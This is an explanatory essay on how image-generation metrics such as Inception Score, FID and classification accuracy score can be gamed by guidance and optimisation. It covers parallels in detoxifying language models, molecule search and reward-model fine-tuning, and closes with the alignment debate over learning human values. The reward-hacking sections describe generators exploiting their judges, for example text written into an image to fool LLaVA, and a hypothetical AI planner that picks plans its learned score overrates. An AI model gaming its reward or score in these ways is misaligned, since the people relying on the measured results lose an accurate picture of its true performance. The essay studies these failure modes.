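Suppose a generator can make only 1,000 images, one per label, and Inception gives each image's label a probability of 1. Averaged over the images, every label has a probability of 1/1,000, so each image's divergence from that average is $\log 1{,}000$ and the Inception Score is 1,000, the maximum. The images could all be static that nobody would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues' abstract patterns for AlexNet are a partial example of such a set.

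In Barratt and Sharma's number-line example, two equally common classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at −1 and 1, and the classifier is perfect. A generator gets the best possible Inception Score (IS) by putting half of its samples infinitely far to the left and half infinitely far to the right, where the classifier assigns all probability to one class. Samples spread evenly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the real data. A large guidance scale similarly moves samples away from the other classes, so it can raise IS while making the samples less like the data. Ho and Salimans acknowledge that IS rewards easily classified images "by design".

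The score also depends on the version of Inception used. Barratt and Sharma tried two versions of Inception-v3 with accuracies of 77.2% and 77.7%, and the same real CIFAR-10 photographs scored 9.7 with one and 10.9 with the other. A researcher who scored two generators with different versions could mistake a difference of that size for progress.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID does use real images. A program runs the real and generated images through Inception and records 2,048 numbers, or features, for each one, from the layer just before the labels. It then compares the two sets:

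$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of those features, which describe how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

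With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, but 4 and 1 in generated ones, the distance is $(3-4)^2+(2-1)^2=2$. The second term grows when guidance makes the samples too uniform, so FID can detect a loss of variety within a class that IS would miss.

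FID compares only the means and covariances of image features. A feature that equals −1 in half of the images and 1 in the other half has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standard bell curve. If the feature followed one of these patterns in the real images and the other in the generated images, it would add nothing to FID.

Neither IS nor FID depends on which class the user requested. If a generator drew a teapot for every "corgi" and a corgi for every "teapot", the whole set of images would stay the same, and so would both scores. Precision and recall have the same weakness unless somebody computes them separately for each class.

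Ho and Salimans's results for 128×128 ImageNet pictures, made in 256 steps, show how the two scores can diverge:

| Guidance weight $w$ | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reports an IS of 165 for real photographs at this resolution. Both scores improve up to $w=0.3$, where IS is close to that figure. Beyond that point, IS keeps rising to more than two and a half times the value for real photographs. This further rise means that the samples become easier for Inception to label, not that they look more like photographs.

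FID alone is ambiguous too. It is nearly the same at $w=0$ and $w=1$ because the greater variety at $w=0$ offsets the clearer pictures at $w=1$. Choosing $w$ by FID would give 0.3, while choosing by IS would give 4. People might well name more of the pictures correctly at $w=4$, but neither score measures that.

### Do the scores agree with people?

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) used heatmaps to show which parts of generated portraits affect FID. FID was most sensitive to things like seat belts and suits, and less sensitive to the faces. Inception turns the features that FID uses into scores for the ImageNet labels in one simple step, and ImageNet has no label for a person or a face.

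They then tried to lower FID without improving any pictures. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, gave each image a sampling weight to minimize the weighted set's FID, and drew 50,000 images using those weights. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and by 72% for pictures of places. An improvement that large should be easy to see, but the researchers couldn't see a clear one. The images with the largest and smallest weights had visible flaws about equally often.

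This experiment changed only how often each image appeared. In theory, guidance does the same by weighting the generator's images by $p(y\mid x)^s$. A better FID after guidance could therefore come partly from a new mix of images that improves the match in Inception's features but makes no difference to people.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also recomputed the distance for the reweighted faces with other networks. It fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, but by only 4.3% with CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Measuring the distance with a second classifier trained on the same labels would therefore have shown much of the same improvement, even though people couldn't see it in the images.

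A similar effect can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that its faces were visibly more distorted than StyleGAN2's, even though the two models had about the same FID and recall. An earlier study had also found that people preferred StyleGAN2's faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same thing can happen when an ImageNet classifier is used in sampling, which would include Dhariwal and Nichol's method. They still consider FID reliable for tracking progress within a single training run.

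Their datasets contained faces, cats, cars, places and dogs, and ImageNet's labels fit some of these poorly. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) also found problems on ImageNet, where Inception's features might be more relevant. The study collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants about images from 41 generators, trained on four datasets. Participants saw either a generated image or a training photograph and said whether it was real or fake. The more often they mistook a generator's images for real ones, the more realistic those images must have been.

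Outside the simple CIFAR-10 dataset, none of the common scores computed with Inception correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. On ImageNet, diffusion models fooled people more often than GANs did, yet GANs often had the better Fréchet Inception distance (FID). Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, brought the Fréchet distance much closer to people's judgments. Using a better classifier didn't seem to be enough, since ConvNeXt, trained on a larger set with more labels, produced heatmaps with the same narrow focus on single objects as Inception's.

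Stein and colleagues also compared two guidance scales, 1.5 and 4, in a diffusion model called DiT. People mistook more of the strongly guided images for photographs, but these images were less varied within each class. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which is higher for more diverse sets. Across all classes together, strong guidance raised the score for almost every network they used to extract features, probably because it makes classes more distinct from one another. Measuring variety only across the whole set would therefore miss the loss within classes.

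The DINOv2-based distance got worse with strong guidance, as it should when variety falls, but was still very good. Stein and colleagues note that it weights realism more heavily than variety.

Their participants judged realism, so agreement with them shows only whether an image looks like a photograph. A realistic picture of an empty lawn would pass this test even if the user had asked for a corgi.

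### Training a classifier on the samples

The classification accuracy score (CAS) does depend on the requested labels. To compute it, Ravuri and Vinyals replace every photograph in ImageNet's training set with an image generated for the same class, train a new classifier on the generated images, and measure its accuracy on real photographs. If the generator swapped corgis and teapots, the new classifier would learn the swapped labels and mislabel real photographs of both.

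They tested BigGAN-deep at several levels of truncation, a setting that restricts the random numbers a GAN starts from. A lower truncation value gives clearer but less varied pictures, much like a higher guidance scale. They also tested VQ-VAE-2, a generator that compresses images into a code and learns to produce new codes. It can also compress and rebuild a real photograph, which gives a nearly identical copy. All the pictures were 256×256:

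| Images used for training | CAS | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 | 2.5 |
| Copies rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.9% | 204 | 8.7 |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 42.7% | 109 | 11.8 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 39.1% | 215 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 5.1% | 339 | 20.8 |

At a truncation of 0.2, BigGAN-deep's Inception Score (IS) was slightly higher than that of real photographs, but a classifier trained on its images labelled only 5.1% of real photographs correctly. At a truncation of 1.0, BigGAN-deep had a better IS and FID than the near-perfect copies, even though the copies were far more useful for training a classifier. Inception's features must therefore respond strongly to small differences that people hardly notice.

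CAS also identified failures in individual classes that IS and FID had not revealed. At a truncation of 1.5, the new classifier misclassified every real photograph from four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula.

People may still be able to recognise pictures that get a low CAS. The pictures at a truncation of 0.2 are clearer than the others, and the classifier trained on them most likely failed because they were too alike to prepare it for the variety in real pictures. When Ravuri and Vinyals added some of the least varied pictures to the real training set instead of replacing it, the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses about 0.2 percentage points more often.

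A high CAS can also mislead. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator could mix realistic images with pure noise and still score well in theory. If half of the images in every class were static, the classifier could still learn what it needed from the other half. A generator that memorised its training photographs would also score perfectly.

CAS can reward shortcuts too, because the real test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs. Suppose all the "corgi" samples are empty lawns. A classifier trained on them would learn to label grass as a corgi and would then correctly label some real photographs of corgis on grass.

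### Newer scores, and models trained on them

By 2026, FID no longer distinguished the best generators' images from real photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) calculate an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's validation photographs against its training photographs. Many recent generators have better reported scores, of about 1.5 or lower, even though people can still easily tell their images from real ones.

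Yang and colleagues say the field has spent nearly a decade doing "gradient descent" on FID by keeping whatever lowered it. Choosing a guidance scale by FID is a small example. They trained a generator on FID directly, which had seemed impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a training step can handle. Their method stores the features of many recent images, computes FID from all of them, and adjusts the generator using only the newest thousand or so. One generator reached an FID of 0.72, less than half the figure for real photographs.

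They also trained generators on Fréchet distances computed with newer networks. The pictures often looked better but had a worse FID, so FID can put generators in the wrong order. Their replacement for it divides the generated images' distance by that of real photographs:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}.$$

Here $G$ is the set of generated images, $T$ and $V$ are the training and validation photographs, and $\phi$ is the network that supplies the features. Real photographs score 1 by definition. By FID alone, the generator with an FID of 0.72 would score about 0.43. Generators score worse on FDr⁶, the average of this ratio over six networks. The best one reached 1.89 after training on Fréchet distances, and earlier ones were much further from 1. But a generator trained on such distances may improve its score partly by fitting the particular networks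 used in training.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *AdvFD* that this happens with Inception, and call it "Fréchet hacking". They first took a finished generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its pictures, solely to lower FID. The pattern was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They then trained a generator on the Inception distance. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, that distance improved by 29.4%, while the CLIP distance, which was not a training target, worsened by 8.5%.

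The evidence about scores that combine several networks is thinner. Gao and colleagues argue that adding more fixed networks leaves gaps, because a generator can still drift towards errors that none of them detects. Their own method adds a network that keeps learning during training. It alternates between updating this network to increase the distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. (The network could cheat by doubling all its features, which would quadruple the distance, so the method first rescales them by their spread in real images.)

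This lowered the combined ratios by 32% to 41% compared with training on fixed networks, including ratios that covered networks not used in training. Gao and colleagues also show cleaner pictures. But the percentages are based on Fréchet distances, which, like FID, don't depend on which class the user requested, so a generator that produced teapots when asked for corgis and corgis when asked for teapots would score just as well.

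### Checks that test the samples more directly

A held-out classifier can at least test whether a sample matches the requested label. It should differ from the guiding classifier in both training data and architecture, since much of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' artificial improvement also appeared with ResNet-50. CLIP would be better than another ImageNet classifier. The held-out classifier's agreement rate also needs a baseline from real photographs of the same classes.

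The comparison is most useful across several guidance scales. If the guiding classifier's confidence keeps rising while the held-out classifier's accuracy stalls or falls, guidance is probably exploiting quirks of the guiding classifier. But the two classifiers could both rely on a shortcut such as grass, and CLIP also makes errors, like the "wooden spoon" mistake described earlier. And if researchers use the held-out classifier to choose the guidance scale, it is no longer an independent check.

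Asking people to name the samples without a hint tests directly whether they match the human concept, but it takes many answers. If people correctly name 70% of real photographs, researchers would need about 1,400 real and 1,400 generated images, with one answer per image, to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 65% for the generated ones. Finding rare failures also takes many images. Even if people recognised all of 300 random samples from an easy class, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

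Human viewers also can't detect faint patterns that only networks respond to, though these patterns could matter if someone later trains another network on the images. If most viewers can't tell a Pembroke corgi from a Cardigan, their answers won't show whether guidance has confused the two, so testing fine distinctions requires expert viewers.

A naming test can't detect a loss of variety, so researchers can also list subtypes of the class before looking at any samples, such as corgis seen from the front, from behind, asleep or wet. People then sort real and generated images into these subtypes, and the researchers compare the shares. A hundred real and a hundred generated images would easily reveal a fall in rear views from 50% to 2%, as in the earlier example. Rare subtypes need more images, because a subtype that makes up 1% of real photographs would be missing from about 37% of random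 sets of a hundred, even if the generator were perfect.

This check can only detect the loss of subtypes that somebody thought to list, so it would miss the removal of "corgi in a car" if nobody had listed it. A Vendi score computed separately for each class doesn't need a list and could reveal a loss of variety, but it wouldn't identify what had disappeared. Sorting the images with a classifier would save work, but the classifier might be less reliable on the unusual images that guidance tends to remove.

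## Does the same happen with text, molecules and learned rewards?

Classifiers also steer language models and molecule generators, and developers train image generators on scores from other models. In each setting, researchers have raised the score beyond what an independent check could confirm. But the outputs are rarely as meaningless as the static that fooled AlexNet. With text, people mostly agree that a steered model is less toxic, and the harm is that the classifier wrongly rejects some harmless text.

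### Steering text away from toxicity

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters that had learned from web pages. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that depend on the text so far. They tried three ways to make it less toxic:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents with high toxicity scores and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents.
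- **Filtering the outputs.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- **Steering with a gradient.** A method called PPLM changes the model's internal activations in the direction that lowers a classifier's toxicity score, while limiting how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. This is the closest of the three to classifier guidance.

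Their automatic judge was Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments that people had labelled. It counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. (The service closes at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements with the same judge.) For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 continuations and recorded how often at least one of them scored above 0.5:

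| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The training filter used Perspective's own scores, so its result is the least independent. The other two methods used separate classifiers.

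Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations per model, with at least three of 49 annotators rating each one. The annotators also rated the steered models as less toxic, and across the methods their average rating mostly rose and fell with Perspective's. But among continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. After strong steering, they judged most of these high-scoring continuations to be non-toxic.

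This can happen even if steering hasn't fooled the classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, and the classifier flags 80% of the toxic ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 800 toxic and 90 harmless texts, so about 90% of its flags are right. If steering reduces the number of toxic texts to 50, the same classifier flags 40 toxic texts and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 29% of its flags are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but lowering the score further would mostly remove harmless text.

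Much of that text mentions minorities. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The word is a shortcut feature, like grass in photographs of corgis.

### Whose text disappears

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model, with several methods, including PPLM and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller language model. They then measured the effect on harmless text directly, as perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 50 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens.

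PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The researchers also compared tweets in African-American English with equivalents in White-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English versions. As the researchers raised GeDi's strength setting, which works much like a guidance scale, this ratio rose to almost 400.

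Perplexity only measures how well a model predicts existing text, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the steered and original models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found all the steered models less toxic, but more than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt. Ratings for relevance, fluency and style were consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English.

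Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the labelled comments. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so the name of a minority becomes a shortcut feature for toxicity. Annotators who don't know African-American English also mistake harmless sentences for toxic ones. In the second case, the classifier may have learned the annotators' concept quite accurately, but the annotators disagree with the people who speak the dialect. If the human concept is defined as "what people label as toxic", it therefore depends on who does the labelling.

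PPLM's limit on how far the predictions could move didn't prevent any of this. As with the grassy backgrounds, the prior offers little protection, because text that never mentions gay people is ordinary and a model can avoid the subject without moving far from its prior.

The damage can also be hard to see in the training loss. Welbl and colleagues found larger increases in loss on text about women actors than about men, and on tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. But they prove that a small increase doesn't rule out a large bias. Suppose an output filter rejects each text about women actors 99% of the time and accepts everything else. Each such text keeps at least one hundredth of its original probability, so its total loss rises by at most $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. Over 100 tokens, that is at most 0.046 per token, compared with the original model's loss of about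 3.41 per token on this kind of text. The filter could therefore remove almost all text about women actors from the model's output while raising the loss on such text by only about 1%.

Reward models, which developers now often use to train language models, have a similar bias. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African-American English. The models often scored it below White mainstream English, and steered conversations towards the mainstream dialect even when the prompt was in African-American English.

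### Molecules and a second opinion

In drug design, a classifier can predict whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein, and a generator can search for molecules that the classifier scores highly. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) reported that this search can go wrong in ways that the usual performance measures miss. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated the earlier paper's main experiment and disputed its interpretation of the results.

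The experiment used three proteins, with 667 to 842 tested molecules for each, of which 40 to 140 were active. For each protein, Renz and colleagues split the molecules into two halves and trained three random forests. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. The first two forests were trained on the same half with different random seeds, and the third was trained on the other half. The researchers used the first forest to guide the search and the other two only to check the results.

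Three generators then searched for molecules that the guiding forest scored highly. One mutated and recombined molecules and kept the highest-scoring ones. Another wrote molecules as strings of characters and repeatedly trained on its own best ones. The third searched a numerical space in which each point represents a molecule. None of them followed a classifier's gradient, so this was a search rather than guidance in the strict sense.

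The guiding score rose throughout, but the two checking scores ended up much lower than it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators had exploited quirks of one forest or of the half of the data it had been trained on. They recommended stopping the search once the checking scores stop improving.

But a widening gap can have a simpler cause. Suppose each forest's score is a molecule's true activity plus an independent error, and that activity and error follow normal distributions with the same spread. A molecule's expected checking score is then only half as far above average as its guiding score. As the search raises the guiding score from 1 to 4 above average, the expected checking score rises from 0.5 to 2 above average, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 2. Picking the highest scorers from a list of real molecules would produce the same gap, because molecules with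 high scores tend to have errors that raised their scores.

Langevin and colleagues checked this by setting aside a tenth of the real molecules before training and adding close chemical variants of them. Among the molecules in this set with the highest guiding scores, the score from the forest trained on the other half already differed from the guiding score by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, EGFR, real molecules with guiding scores between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from that forest.

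Langevin and colleagues then used these disagreements to predict the range of checking scores that each stage of the search should produce, and the observed scores never fell below it. This test is lenient because the range was meant to contain 95% of individual molecules, while the observed scores were averages over many. An average can be far from its expected value and still fall within that range. They accept that the generators may also have exploited quirks.

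Their other experiment is more persuasive. They built two tasks in which the forests' predictions for real molecules agreed from the start. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. In the other, they doubled the number of trees and required each final branch of a tree to contain at least three molecules. The same three generators then produced no major gap between the scores. But Langevin and colleagues also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues had used random ones from a large database. The searches therefore began close to the forests' training data, which could account for part of the improvement.

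They blame small, noisy datasets rather than the generators. This makes little difference to a chemist who wants an active molecule, because the guiding score in the original experiment was too high either way. But it does change the remedy, since better data and a more stable classifier should help more than a better search.

Agreement between the forests didn't make the molecules useful, either. Even in the new tasks, the generator that wrote strings produced repeated tetrazole rings (small rings made mostly of nitrogen) and long chains with bonds between sulphur atoms, which Langevin and colleagues call highly unlike drugs. The forests had only learned to predict activity, so the score didn't penalize molecules that were unstable or couldn't be made. The forests had probably also seen few molecules like these, so their agreement is weak evidence that the molecules are active.

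Reviews from the past two years still treat this as an open problem. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) considers a flawed score a fairly limited problem when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, and a larger one when a generator optimises it. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) gives an example with docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, but these chains also make the molecule harder to produce and less able to pass through membranes.

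### Training an image generator on a judge's score

Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone. Fine-tuning changes them, so the generator produces different pictures even after the judge is gone. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in this way. Their method treats each denoising step as a decision and gives a reward $r$ for the finished picture $x_0$. It changes the weights in the direction

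$$E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the prompt. In other words, the generator makes a batch of pictures, the judge scores them, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

The judge only has to score finished pictures, so it doesn't need a gradient or training on noisy drafts. Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe each picture. A program called BERTScore then measured how closely the description matched the prompt.

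Black and colleagues trained the model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", combining 45 animals with three activities. The original model never succeeded with the dolphin, but training on all the prompts together improved results even on such difficult ones. The researchers inspected the pictures and judged that they matched the prompts much better after training. Nearly all of the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't ask for this. The researchers suggest that animals on bicycles may appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or that simple drawings may be easier for LLaVA to recognise.

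Prompts that asked for a certain number of animals gave worse results. In an appendix, Black and colleagues report that the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, a mistake anyone could see by counting them. LLaVA was apparently influenced by the writing, much as CLIP was by the words "space bar".

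This failure is easy to see, unlike a faint pixel pattern. The method never uses the judge's gradient, so it can only reinforce tricks that the generator already produces occasionally. Stable Diffusion sometimes puts garbled words in its pictures, but it would take much longer to produce a precise pattern across thousands of pixels by chance.

### Penalties for leaving the prior

Black and colleagues limited the size of each update but not the total drift from the original model, and they left the problem of excessive optimisation to later work. The usual remedy is a penalty on that drift. Let $p(x)$ be the original generator's distribution and $\pi(x)$ the fine-tuned one. Training then maximises

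$$E_\pi[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p),$$

and the best possible result is

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, this is again the target of classifier guidance, with a scale of $1/\beta$. A penalty weight of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a guidance scale of 10. With no penalty, the prior drops out of the formula, and the ideal generator would make only the highest-scoring pictures.

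The penalty has the same weakness as the prior in guidance. It should discourage garbled captions if the original generator seldom produced them, but it barely discourages a shortcut that is common in ordinary pictures. The cartoon style might persist under a fairly strong penalty if the original generator already drew many of its cycling animals that way.

In its example, *GARDO* (2025) trains a generator on a score for text in pictures, computed by software that reads characters. Ordinary training raises this score while the pictures get worse. A constant penalty keeps the generator close to the original model, but it also stops the generator from finding good pictures that the original never made. *GARDO* applies the penalty selectively, based on how uncertain the reward is, and reports better quality and variety than training without this safeguard.

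### Several judges at once

Another option is to average the scores of several judges. This works if their errors are independent, but judges trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, which an optimiser can still exploit. Suppose every judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging $k$ judges leaves an error variance of $0.5+0.5/k$, which is 0.625 for four judges and never falls below 0.5.

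*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem. The paper tested rewards for attractiveness and for fit to the prompt, and training on either kind could produce unrealistic pictures with high scores. The rewards all gave high scores to pictures with visible artefacts. Adding a small model trained to penalise artefacts made the pictures noticeably more realistic. That model learned from collected examples, so it may not help with a kind of artefact that nobody has noticed yet.

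Averaging was more successful with Langevin and colleagues' larger random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, and doubling the number of trees, together with the rule about final branches, helped bring the forests into agreement. But this agreement was only between classifiers, and nobody tested whether the molecules were active.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. By that definition, agreement among automatic judges can't show that a method has fixed reward hacking. *PAST* (2026) describes the problem as still unresolved in diffusion models trained with reinforcement learning. Its remedy adds rewards at intermediate steps so that training depends less on the final score.

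### Checking against a laboratory

A generated image of a corgi is a failure by definition if nobody can recognise the corgi, but a molecule's activity doesn't depend on whether anyone recognises it. If a generator proposes a structure that looks absurd to every chemist and a laboratory finds that it blocks the protein, the classifier's prediction was correct despite the chemists' judgment. Testing activity therefore requires making the molecule and measuring it, rather than asking people to name or rate it.

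Such measurements are slow, and the search experiments above didn't include any. But measurements can correct the classifier as well as test it, and *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* recommends repeatedly retraining on diverse, experimentally verified data. If the long chains that raised a docking score turned out not to bind, the next model could learn that. Recorded measurements may also be wrong, and Langevin and colleagues list molecules with questionable recorded activity in one of the original datasets.

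Drug designers also care about qualities that are harder to measure, such as whether a molecule looks worth pursuing. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023) trained a scoring function on chemists' preferences and used it to steer a generator. Molecules with favourable scores had reasonably sized fragments and groups typical of drugs, while those with unfavourable scores had long flexible chains and reactive parts. The outside standard is again a human concept, and the researchers checked the generated molecules by looking at some examples themselves. A stricter test would be to show the molecules to chemists who didn't know which way the generator had been steered.

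## What do generated faces show about learning human values?

Researchers have tried to turn one human concept, chemists' taste, into a score. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether a machine could learn human values as a whole in a similar way. Part of their disagreement is about computer-generated pictures of faces.

### Faces with noses

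In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that human value is fragile. A machine that pursued all but one of the things people care about could produce a worthless future. If it left out boredom, for example, it might give people the same excellent experience over and over.

Katja Grace responded in 2022 in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. She pointed out that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But systems trained on photographs of faces don't leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected pictures from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website of generated faces. Almost none of the site's faces had an obvious anatomical fault, though she once saw one made of neon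 green goo.

Grace compares an adult who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before systems that learn from large amounts of data became so successful. If values are like faces, a learned version might miss some details and still lead to a future that people would consider very good.

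Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, makes a similar point in an interview summarised in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. AI systems can recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can specify precisely how to do either, and he asks why human preferences should be different.

The faces are good evidence that training on examples can capture features that nobody thought to list. They provide less evidence about rare failures. If a generator makes one monstrous face in a million, its users lose nothing, and its developers can train it again. But a system that made a million independent decisions at the same error rate would have a 63% chance of making at least one error, which would matter a great deal if a single error could do permanent harm.

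### The most face-like picture

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted that AI can work out what a face is, but replied that if you asked such a system for the most face-like thing possible, the result wouldn't look much like a human face. Among other objections, he questioned whether anyone could aim a system at a human concept in the first place.

"Most face-like" has no obvious meaning for a generator. The website used StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a list of random numbers into a face. Each number follows a bell curve centred on zero, so the list with the highest probability density is all zeros. One critic of Soares's reply fed zeros to a later version, StyleGAN2-ADA, and got a normal face.

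However, the most probable input may not produce the most probable picture, because the generator stretches some regions of its input space and squeezes others. For example, if $z$ follows a standard normal distribution and the output is $e^z$, the density of the inputs peaks at $z=0$, which gives an output of 1, but the density of the outputs peaks at about 0.37.

The most probable output can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Typical sequences have about 60 heads, and each is less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are vastly more of them. Similarly, a language model may assign the highest probability to an essay of a single word. Sampling from a distribution is therefore different from searching for its maximum, even when the distribution is exactly right.

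Soares more likely had in mind a classifier, or the discriminator that helped train the GAN. The most face-like picture would then be the one with the highest face score. For ordinary classifiers, the evidence mostly supports him. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for high-scoring pictures without a good generator, they got abstract patterns and static. Santurkar and colleagues got better pictures using an adversarially robust classifier, but they didn't search for the highest-scoring one.

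People might fail this test too. Nobody knows which picture would most strongly activate the face-detecting parts of a particular person's brain, and it could look bizarre. Cartoonists exaggerate faces in ways that no photograph would match. So if the image a classifier scores highest as a face looked strange, that wouldn't prove that the classifier lacks the human concept of a face, or that it is useless for recognising ordinary ones. It would be a problem mainly for a system that acts by searching for whatever the classifier scores highest.

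### Choosing a plan by its score

Soares's supporters argue that a system pursuing human values would have to do something like this. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way of telling which essays are excellent, because the ability to produce typical essays isn't enough. Similarly, a system that chooses among plans needs to score how good each plan's results would be, and it will favour the plans with the highest scores.

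Suppose a learned score is exactly right for 9,999 plans in 10,000, but gives the remaining one an undeserved top score. The chance of choosing a falsely scored plan depends on how many random plans the system compares:

| Plans compared | Chance that the winner has a false score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The score is equally accurate in every row. Looking at one generated face at a time is like the first row, and searching for the best plan is like the last, so a score that stays reliable under heavy optimisation is harder to learn than a model of typical cases.

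The table assumes that the errors are large. If the learned score $U'$ differs from the true value $U$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible plan, choosing the plan with the highest $U'$ costs little:

$$U(\text{chosen})\ge U'(\text{chosen})-\varepsilon\ge U'(\text{best})-\varepsilon\ge U(\text{best})-2\varepsilon.$$

Here "best" means the plan with the highest true value. AI Impacts describes a similar possibility, in which a large region around a person's values is also good by that person's standards. But the proof requires a limit on the largest error, while tests on typical cases mostly measure the average error. In the table's example, the average error is tiny, but the largest error leads to a bad choice.

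One reply is that agents don't have to search for whatever most strongly triggers their own concepts. A person who wants friends thinks of a few people they might call. They don't look for the creature that would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness, and they wouldn't want to even if they could. This describes how people behave, and it puts them near the top of the table. But a more capable planner might consider far more options, or learn to generate options that score well by its own measure, so the protection may weaken as planning improves.

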